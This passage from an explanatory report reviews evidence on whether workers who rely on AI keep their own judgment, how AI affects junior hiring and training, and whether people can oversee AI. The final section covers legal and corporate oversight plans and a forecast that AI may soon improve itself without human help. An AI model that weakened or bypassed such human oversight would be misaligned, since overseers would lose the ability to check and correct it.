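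A well-known 2024 paper that seemed to offer much better evidence can't be used, because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had taken over much of the work of thinking up new materials at a large company's laboratory, and that the scientists there had moved to evaluating the AI's ideas. Gathmann and colleagues and Dillon and colleagues both cite the paper in their reviews of earlier research, as do many other papers from that period.

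The evidence on hard cases is mixed and mostly indirect. Engineers spent about as much time as before on debugging, which often means working out why something fails when no rule gives the answer. German workers did less investigating. Graduates taught more, which surely involves some judgment, but the surveys didn't record whom or what they taught.

Setting goals is the kind of judgment economists expect to become more valuable, but hardly anyone has measured it. The best signs come from people who were free to choose their work. Open-source developers with free access to Copilot contributed to about 15 more projects that were new to them, and their exposure to new programming languages rose by about 22%. The engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* used agents largely for work outside their usual tasks, such as jobs they would otherwise have put off, so somebody had to decide that those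 jobs were now worth doing. Employees whose managers assign every task have less chance to make such choices.

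## Whether people who rely on AI keep their own judgment

People who check AI's work have to be able to recognize its mistakes, and they may get less practice at that if they hand over most of the drafting. Because a person can produce excellent work with a tool while losing the ability to judge that work, researchers have to test people without the tool to find out whether this happens. They have done so with patent lawyers, doctors, programmers and students, and the results are mixed.

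### Patent lawyers

A patent claim is a sentence defining what an inventor can stop others from making. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that hold up in court, so patent work is a good place to look for a loss of judgment. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*

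According to PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the researchers invited 24 firms that regularly do patent work for Google. They randomly chose 90 lawyers to receive InFlow, an unreleased Google writing assistant. The other 43 kept their usual legal software and got InFlow only after the trial. InFlow could rewrite or insert passages on request, comment on a draft as an editor or an expert might, and look for inconsistencies. The lawyer still decided what to ask for and what to keep.

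After about 10 days, and again after about 90, each lawyer wrote part of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings. Those who had InFlow could use it. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft full of errors without any AI. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece without knowing who had used AI. Some errors in patent drafts are easy to list, such as using the words "must" or "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. But the graders also scored how broadly and flexibly a lawyer had worded the claims, which can't be judged with a checklist.

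| Task | Lawyers who finished it, without and with InFlow | Effect of InFlow on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days, InFlow allowed | 35 and 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft after 90 days, InFlow allowed | 31 and 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review after 90 days, no AI | 29 and 62 | +0.45 SD for seniors, no gain for juniors |

The first of these effects is about 10 percentile points. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years of experience) improved their drafts more than seniors did. Without the tool, only the seniors did better than colleagues who had never had it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the juniors' scores spread out, with more strong ones and more weak ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, quotes Autor as calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because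 only people who already had "foundational mental models" improved their own skills.

The senior lawyers were better at finding faults after three months of AI-assisted drafting, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Bainbridge's argument, that people lose any skill they hand over to a machine. Perhaps they improved because accepting and rejecting suggestions all day is itself review work. The test may also have favored them, since the researchers used AI to generate the faulty draft and the lawyers may have learned which mistakes AI text tends to contain. Knowing those mistakes would help anyone who oversees AI, but it is a narrower skill than legal judgment.

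The juniors' result is much less certain. Of the 24 juniors who did the unaided review, only seven had worked without InFlow. If scores vary as much within each group as they did among the lawyers without AI, the margin of error around the juniors' average effect is roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, wide enough to include a true gain as large as the seniors' or an equally large loss. By the same rough calculation, the margin is about half an SD for the seniors and about one SD for the difference between seniors and juniors. An analysis that allowed for differences between firms might narrow these margins somewhat, but a comparison group of seven is too small to show whether juniors learn less than seniors.

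About a third of the lawyers also dropped out before the final review. The dropout rates were similar, at 33% without InFlow and 31% with it, so the tool doesn't seem to have driven people away, but those who left one group could still have differed from those who left the other. Autor's (2025) registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants and had them correct drafts in both rounds. In the actual trial, they corrected drafts only at the end, so there is no early score to show whether the seven juniors started out level with the other 17.

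Google ran the study and paid for it, and Autor's six co-authors work there. The firms depend on Google for some of their business. MIT's human-subjects committee decided that MIT was not engaged in the research, although Google's representatives described the paper to Fortune as independent work that Autor did as a visiting fellow. According to the registered plan, the sizes of the two groups partly reflected Google's "product user acquisition goals". The graders were outsiders who didn't know who had used the tool, which removes the most obvious way to bias the scores. Google's role is a better reason to be careful with the results that favor the tool than with the juniors' result, which a seller of drafting software would not have wanted.

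### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists who search the bowel for adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American. They received software that flags adenomas on the live image, but it was available only on some days.

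In the three months before they got the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, or 60 fewer per 1,000.

Margondai and colleagues list the objections that other doctors published to the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered only 19 specialists and had no control group. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

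Another possible objection seems weaker than the others. In an earlier randomized trial, software of the same type didn't improve detection, so critics could argue that doctors are unlikely to come to depend on it. But doctors may relax because they believe the software will catch what they miss, whether or not it does.

If the decline in the detection rate is real, it could come from a loss of ability or a loss of attention, and the rate alone can't show which. A specialist who has forgotten what a flat, pale adenoma looks like needs retraining, while one who has got used to waiting for an alert may recover after a few weeks without alerts.

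Research on airline pilots comes closer to separating the two. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots' manual control stayed largely intact but their thinking suffered. They became worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. Margondai and colleagues treat this work as the best-established model of how automation affects skill.

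Bainbridge had expected manual skills to fade too. Casner's finding is more worrying for people who oversee AI, because the skills that faded are close to the ones that oversight requires. A lawyer might still write fluent contract language long after losing the ability to see which clause will cause trouble. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a lawyer can ask a language model to explain a clause and learn from the explanations that are right, whereas pilots can't get explanations from an autopilot.

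Evidence from older tools is a reason to doubt that relying on AI inevitably weakens people's judgment. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be because healthier people use more technology. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the pupil to work out which sum to do, whereas a language model can do both. Margondai and colleagues think this difference might make AI an exception, but say that early studies offer only limited support for that idea.

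### Learning a new skill with AI

Pilots and endoscopists had a skill to lose. Programmers who learn a new tool with AI beside them may never acquire it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The library was Trio, which helps Python programs handle several operations at once, according to Aktagon's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). On a later test without the assistant, the programmers who had been given it understood the concepts less well than the others and were worse at reading and debugging code. They hadn't been significantly faster either, as *Brainrot* (2026) reports, and the loss was greatest among those who used the assistant passively.

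Programmers who supervise an AI agent have to read code and find faults in it, and the participants were weakest in these skills. But the experiment was short, had only 52 participants, and let them choose how to use the assistant. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Consultants learned nothing measurable from a similar experience, but they lost nothing either. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe an experiment with 573 participants. They gave some consultants ChatGPT and training in using it for data science problems outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions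 without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

A firm that needs a few charts may be content with consultants who get good results using AI. But it has a problem if it asks the same consultants to approve an analysis done by AI, because those results don't show that they can tell a sound analysis from a bad one.

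### Asking for answers

In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler task. They paid online participants to solve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some participants had an AI assistant for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The session took about 15 minutes.

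In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, and the others solved 74%. Part of that gap was an unintended result of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They dropped anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone without AI at the start, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

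Afterward the participants said how they had used the assistant. The table covers the second experiment.

| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Solved without it | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had an assistant, so almost all of the loss was among those who asked for answers. However, participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The groups' starting scores didn't differ significantly, but three easy problems are a crude measure, and people who had the assistant but didn't ask it for answers were probably more interested in fractions than most.

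Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to multiply fractions. Liu and colleagues think that people get used to instant answers and stop wanting to work things out, which fits the larger number of skipped problems. Pay in the experiment didn't depend on getting the answer right, so participants lost no money by giving up. An accountant who gives up on a discrepancy has more to lose, and may try harder.

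How easily people can get help also matters, and most office workers can ask a chatbot as often as they like. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants used AI more when help was easier to get, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone.

Checking claims with AI's help may not build the skill of checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people judged claims over several weeks. Their accuracy rose while they had AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help didn't detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new claims right after using AI declined.

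### Studies in which AI helped people learn

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), however, found that people can learn more with less effort. In a first study, 65% of 150 people predicted that practicing writing alone would teach more than practicing with AI. Another 2,238 people then rewrote a bad cover letter, took a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, and practiced alone, with an AI tool that applied the principles for them, or not at all. They all then rewrote another letter without help.

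People who had practiced with AI scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practiced alone, and 0.41 SD higher a day later, though they had typed far less while practicing. Practicing alone was no better than not practicing. In a later experiment, people who practiced with AI scored 0.20 SD higher than those who got personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience.

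These scores came from a language model, which rated the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool used. Human readers agreed with it on the whole but saw much smaller differences. When they chose which of two letters deserved a job interview, the selection rate was 54% for letters by people who had practiced with AI and 50% for letters by people who had practiced alone. They saw no difference between AI practice and the editors' feedback. Lira's experiments are good evidence that using AI needn't harm learning, and modest evidence that it teaches people to write letters that get them hired.

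In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students could use any AI tool in half of the sessions. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students from those sessions scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than students from the other sessions. A week later, about three-quarters of that advantage remained, and the essays they then wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant to the question.

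The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and looking things up, a small version of the shift optimists expect at work. As with the fractions, how students used AI seemed to matter. About half of the AI users mainly asked it to explain things, and their gains lasted. About a third had it draft the essay. Their essays were better than other students' in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later.

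Midwest Frontier AI describes a University of Minnesota trial with about 100 law students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, and the other used it only as a final editor. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors who ran the trial, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, and that this surprised the researchers. Since both groups used AI, the trial is better evidence on when to use it than on whether to.

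Among workers, Contractor and Reyes mention one clear case of learning, customer service agents who picked up skills from an AI assistant.

### Why some people gain and others lose

Expertise explains part of the pattern. A senior patent lawyer can see that a suggested claim is too narrow and learn from working out why, while a junior may accept it. In the Middlebury experiment, students with better grades and test scores tended to gain more. Among the accountants described earlier, the experienced ones stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while juniors more often accepted its suggestions.

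But the Polish doctors were among the most experienced people in any of these studies, and if their decline was real, their expertise didn't protect them. Writing ability at the start also made no difference in Lira's experiments.

The results fit better with the idea that the effect depends on which part of the work the tool takes over. The colonoscopy software handled detection, and doctors got worse at detection. Shen and Tamkin's programmers could leave Trio to the assistant, and they failed to learn it. The patent lawyers still had to decide which of InFlow's suggestions to keep, and the senior lawyers got better at deciding what was wrong with a draft. On this reading, people keep the judgment they continue to use, and a tool that drafts does less harm than one that decides, provided the person examines the draft.

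Many people who rely on AI don't keep their own judgment. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Margondai and colleagues cite, those who had more confidence in the AI thought less critically about the task. This is a correlation, like most evidence on how people use AI. Careful people, for example, may ask better questions and learn more whether or not they use a chatbot.

A few studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided what the AI would do. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high school students an unrestricted version of GPT-4 for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints written with their teachers' help. Students with the unrestricted version did better during practice but worse afterward than students who had never had AI. The hints largely removed the harm. In an experiment on recommending physical exercises by Buçinca and colleagues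 (2025), people did better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative than after seeing explanations of its choice alone. So a tool's design, and not just the kind of people who use it, can affect what they learn.

In Lira's last experiment, participants who only read a cover letter written by AI, without practicing, improved as much as those who had practiced with the tool. This doesn't fit the idea that people have to do the work to learn from it. The likely reason is that people can see the principles of a good cover letter, such as using fewer words and a layout that is easier to read, in a finished letter, but they usually can't see why a program crashes by looking at one that works. If that is right, examples will teach style and format quite well but will teach diagnosis badly.

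The length of a study doesn't separate gains from losses either.

| Study | Task | Time with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira | Cover letters | About 4 minutes | Better, also a day later |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions | 10 to 15 minutes | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | An unfamiliar topic | Up to 35 minutes | Better, also a week later |
| Autor and colleagues | Patents | About 3 months | Seniors better, juniors no better on average |
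| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopy | Up to 3 months | Worse, but disputed |

A study's length limits what it can detect. Fifteen minutes of fractions problems can reveal a drop in effort, and a week is enough to see whether people remember facts. Three months may be long enough for a habit of attention to change. None of these studies lasts nearly as long as it takes to become an expert, and firms may hire fewer beginners in the meantime.

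The seniors in the patent trial had learned to draft before tools like InFlow existed, much as Bainbridge's operators had learned to run their plants by hand. The seniors' gains are therefore evidence about adding AI to an existing skill. A lawyer who began practicing with such a tool in 2025 won't count as a senior until 2032.

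## Whether entry-level jobs still lead to judgment roles

To become a senior patent lawyer by 2032, a person first has to be hired as a junior. Beginners in law, accounting and programming spend much of their time on simple tasks, such as reviewing standard contracts or fixing small bugs, and AI is good at many of these. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such tasks as worth little individually, though together they teach the judgment that senior workers need.

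### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare millions of American workers by age and occupation. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. The calculation compared groups within the same firm, so equal cuts across a firm's staff couldn't explain the result. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

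In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed work is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 19% figure can't be compared directly with the 16% figure, which comes from a different method. The within-firm estimate also changed when the team processed the data differently, though its direction stayed the same.

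The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. After 2022, young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as did other young workers.

Employment among the youngest workers was lower in occupations where people used Claude more to hand over whole tasks, by about 10% per standard deviation. Using Claude for help with tasks people did themselves had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2% higher employment among people in their forties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge gained through practice.

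### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. The table shows how much the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for other differences between the occupations.

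| Differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, not statistically reliable |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction, where AI can do little, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

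Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. But if the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped once the pandemic gain was gone, which had happened by November 2022. The pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

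Young people's employment also grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists, even though offshoring should mainly affect work that people can do remotely. Remote work could also hurt beginners by making them harder to train. Other researchers, using online professional profiles, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found a link with AI.

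Education is the most serious difficulty, because controlling for it halves the gap. School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared and weakened their job prospects, in which case the estimate without that control overstates AI's effect. But AI is best at the knowledge that formal education teaches, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if they have other flaws.

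The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the smaller figure could not be distinguished from zero. The results were very similar for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both sources, but differed for education, health care and public administration. The evidence is therefore strongest for the offices where people have traditionally learned law, finance and programming on the job.

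Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weakness in the job market. It also notes that a smaller share of recent graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree than in 2017.

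### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is a more direct test. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the online résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was less than 4% of the firms, but these firms had about 16% of the jobs.

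From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at the adopters and the other firms. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters relative to the other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment kept growing faster at the adopters, as it had since 2015. The drop in junior jobs came mainly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested rival explanations. The result holds when they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm at the same time, and when they allow for industry trends that affect the two groups differently. Junior employment at adopting firms didn't respond differently to unexpected changes in interest rates than it did at other firms. Firms chose whether to adopt, so those planning to manage with fewer juniors may have been the ones that hired AI specialists. But junior employment hadn't been falling at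 these firms before they adopted.

In their analysis of job ads, tasks that AI can help with became less common in adopting firms' ads for junior jobs, but not in their ads for senior jobs. Tasks that had belonged mainly to seniors didn't measurably move into the junior ads. So junior jobs lost some of their execution work without gaining judgment work, at least as advertised. Promotions rose slightly, but far less than hiring fell.

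Some employers seem to expect more of beginners. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC analyzed more than a billion job ads and found that entry-level jobs exposed to AI increasingly require skills that beginners don't have. But an employer can demand experience without offering more responsibility.

Junior hiring started to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems a little early, because the software could do much less then than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have been acting on what they expected AI to do, since not hiring someone is easier than dismissing them later. If those firms expected too much, junior hiring could recover.

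These results seem to contradict experiments in which AI helps beginners most. In one, less experienced customer support agents resolved 30% more problems an hour with AI, while the most experienced gained little. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that such experiments give everyone the same task. In a law firm, however, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner decides on strategy. If the firm uses AI to draft the memos instead of hiring an associate, the beginner loses the job in which AI would have helped.

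### How beginners pay for training

The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm won't pay to teach general skills, even valuable ones, because a rival can hire the worker afterward. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get around this by having beginners earn money for the firm while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

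The next table uses invented figures to show one year of training at a firm that breaks even on its juniors, before and after software can do the same routine work for $20,000.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's routine work | $110,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of senior lawyers' teaching time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Most the firm can pay the junior | $80,000 | −$10,000 |

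Suppose training takes three years and then raises the lawyer's pay by $40,000 a year for 30 years, or $1.2 million in total. The skill is worth as much as before, but the junior would now have to work for three years without pay and also give the firm $30,000, which few people in their twenties can afford. Loans might help, as they do with university tuition, though a bank would have no collateral to take if the borrower stopped paying.

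AI can also make the skill more valuable, which gives firms a reason to keep training people. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces at least $e$ (about 2.7) times as much, a career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career collapse.

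A simplified version of the bargain shows where $e$ comes from. A master keeps everything that an apprentice produces during $T$ years of training, and a fully trained person produces $X$ a year. The apprentice has no money and can leave at any time to earn what he or she can already produce. Let $r$ be the rate at which people discount future income. The apprentice will stay as long as the master has taught only enough by year $t$ to produce $Xe^{-r(T-t)}$ a year. The master's total earnings, discounted to the start, are then

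$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\, X e^{-r(T-t)}\, dt = T X e^{-rT}.$$

This is highest when training lasts $T = 1/r$ years, where $r$ is the discount rate. At a 10% rate, training lasts ten years, and the master has to teach the apprentice enough at the start to produce $X/e$, about 37% of an expert's output.

If AI is worse than a beginning apprentice, apprentices can keep exchanging cheap work for training. If AI is better, nobody has a use for an apprentice at that level, so the master has to give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to exchange for cheap work. When AI matches someone who produces two-thirds as much as an expert, training shrinks from ten years to about four, and the master's earnings from it fall by about a quarter. When AI matches someone who produces 90% as much, training takes about a year and those earnings fall by about three-quarters.

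The expert's own gains from AI can reverse this. In the two-thirds case, the old arrangement would work again if AI also made the expert about 1.8 times as productive. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the two effects are in a race, and "whichever one wins determines whether an apprenticeship is profitable." But the ratio for any real profession is hard to know, and it changes whenever the software improves.

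### Effects on the next generation

Automating entry-level work may leave the next generation with fewer experts, even if each firm's choice is sensible. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which beginners accept low pay for routine work because it lets them watch experts. Each beginner copies the best expert they have worked with, or does better with an original idea. Experts who replace beginners with machines save money immediately, but later generations have fewer good people to learn from. In the model, the market automates more entry-level work than is good for society.

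Ide estimates the loss in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points, as

$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1 - \left(1 - a x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right].$$

Here $a$ is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. Ide sets growth before AI at $g = 2\%$, the share of growth that comes from passing on experience at $x = 65\%$, and the spread of skill among experts at $\theta = 0.5$. Ide also sets $T$, the number of years that people spend first as beginners and then as experts, at 20.

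| Entry-level tasks automated | Loss in annual growth | One-time gain from AI | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.71% | 2.7% lower |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7% | 14.2% lower |

Ide offers these figures to illustrate how large the effect could be. The calculation leaves out any speedup in invention from AI, and Ide assumes that firms never create new junior roles. If the roles came back after twenty years, growth would recover, but the lost experience would still cancel out the one-time gain. Automating tasks that teach nothing would do no harm in this model, so the loss depends on how much people learn from routine work. Ide also considers AI that gives inexperienced people access to expert advice. This makes up for some of the loss but gives beginners less reason to learn by doing.

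Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, automating junior work moves people's earnings to later in life, so fewer people choose careers that take years of experience. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than the juniors, the savings are too small to make up for the later shortage of experts, and output falls in the long run. The transition is still Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off, so Asriyan and colleagues don't treat it as a market failure. A policy that protected junior jobs would also make some people worse off.

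The effect of automation may also depend on how much people already learn at work. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) model people who learn from the tasks they do and later become managers. If people learn a lot at work, cheaper automation increases welfare, partly because it increases learning. If they learn little, the same technology leads to a "human-capital trap". The best policy in the model is to tax the profits from automation and subsidize work on the tasks that machines can't yet do.

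Losing entry-level jobs may matter less if beginners can reach senior work by other routes. A graduate who would have been a junior analyst might start in sales and still reach management. How much this helps depends on whether the other job teaches the same judgment, and a salesperson may never learn to spot a bad financial model.

### Research assistants in economics

In economics, research assistants clean data, write code and run the first estimates in return for training, modest pay and a letter of recommendation. AI can now do much of this work. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, checked the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 2018 and October 2026.

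The share of papers that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after. Part of that drop may be a return to normal, because the share was unusually high in 2021 and 2022. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, it fell 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Economists who published in both periods were 3 to 5 points less likely to thank an assistant after ChatGPT. Among papers that thanked any assistants, the number named did not change.

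The biggest drop was in a small series of papers on statistical methods. Each year from 2018 to 2025, between 29% and 52% of these papers credited an assistant, but in 2026 only 2 of 28 did. In 8 of the 28, the economists said they had used AI, mostly for drafting and coding. Wallsten found the drop only after looking at every field, so it could be chance. Outside the series, credits did not fall more where economists disclosed more AI use.

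Acknowledgments are an indirect measure of hiring, since they depend on whether researchers thank their assistants. They also lag behind hiring, because a paper can appear years after the work on it began, and AI that could carry out a whole analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025. The results are good evidence that AI hadn't quickly replaced most research assistants, but they can't show whether economists have begun to hire fewer of them. Wallsten's own study is a hint of what may follow, because Claude carried it out under Wallsten's direction, including reading and sorting thousands of acknowledgments, which would once have been a typical job for an assistant.

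### Redesigning the first job

If routine work no longer pays for training, firms could design junior jobs around learning. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a senior software engineer describes a team that does this. Newcomers start with small, clear tasks but get no instructions on how to solve them. The tasks then get larger, and newcomers have to define the problem themselves and decide which seniors to ask. Finally, the team asks them to find a problem and try to solve it, which gives them practice in setting goals. The team gives up some output to train them, and a rival could still hire them afterwards.

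Firms could also have beginners correct AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a call-center career that moves from answering calls to handling difficult cases, judging the quality of the AI's conversations, designing those conversations and finally supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms will build such careers or just hire fewer people. It is also unclear how much beginners learn from correcting AI, since the patent-lawyer trial had too few juniors to tell. This training may be easier to pay for, though, because a beginner who catches the software's mistakes is doing work the firm needs. But as the software improves, the remaining mistakes will probably be the ones beginners are least able to see.

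## What this means for plans that keep people in oversight

Many plans for AI depend on someone being able to see those mistakes. In these plans, AI does the work while people direct it, check it and stop it if necessary. The plans come from companies that are turning their staff into managers of AI agents, from lawmakers, and from AI developers who want people to supervise automated research.

### What the plans ask of people

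*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI wrote about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change at the company, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by May 2026. Anthropic expects other companies to follow and predicts that 100 people will increasingly do the work of 1,000, because "each employee will sit atop a pyramid of agents".

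The main law requiring human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk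 systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by then.

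In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works "under human supervision". It has already built what it calls a research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

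Anthropic thinks a similar arrangement is the most likely future, with AI doing most of the development while people set directions and judge results. It reports that people are still much better at choosing goals, though Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of the cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The arrangement may not last long. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's article, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help by the end of 2028.

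All of these plans work only if there are enough oversight jobs, the people in them have the skill to recognize bad work and the time to look at it, and their checks catch the faults.

### The amount of work per overseer

Anthropic's forecast implies a limit on the number of oversight jobs. If 100 people can do the work of 1,000, the other 900 can become overseers only if customers buy ten times as much. Otherwise most of them lose their jobs, like the dismissed worker in the forty-hour example. Margondai and colleagues report that a shift toward verification and oversight is visible in experiments but so far barely visible in labor-market data.

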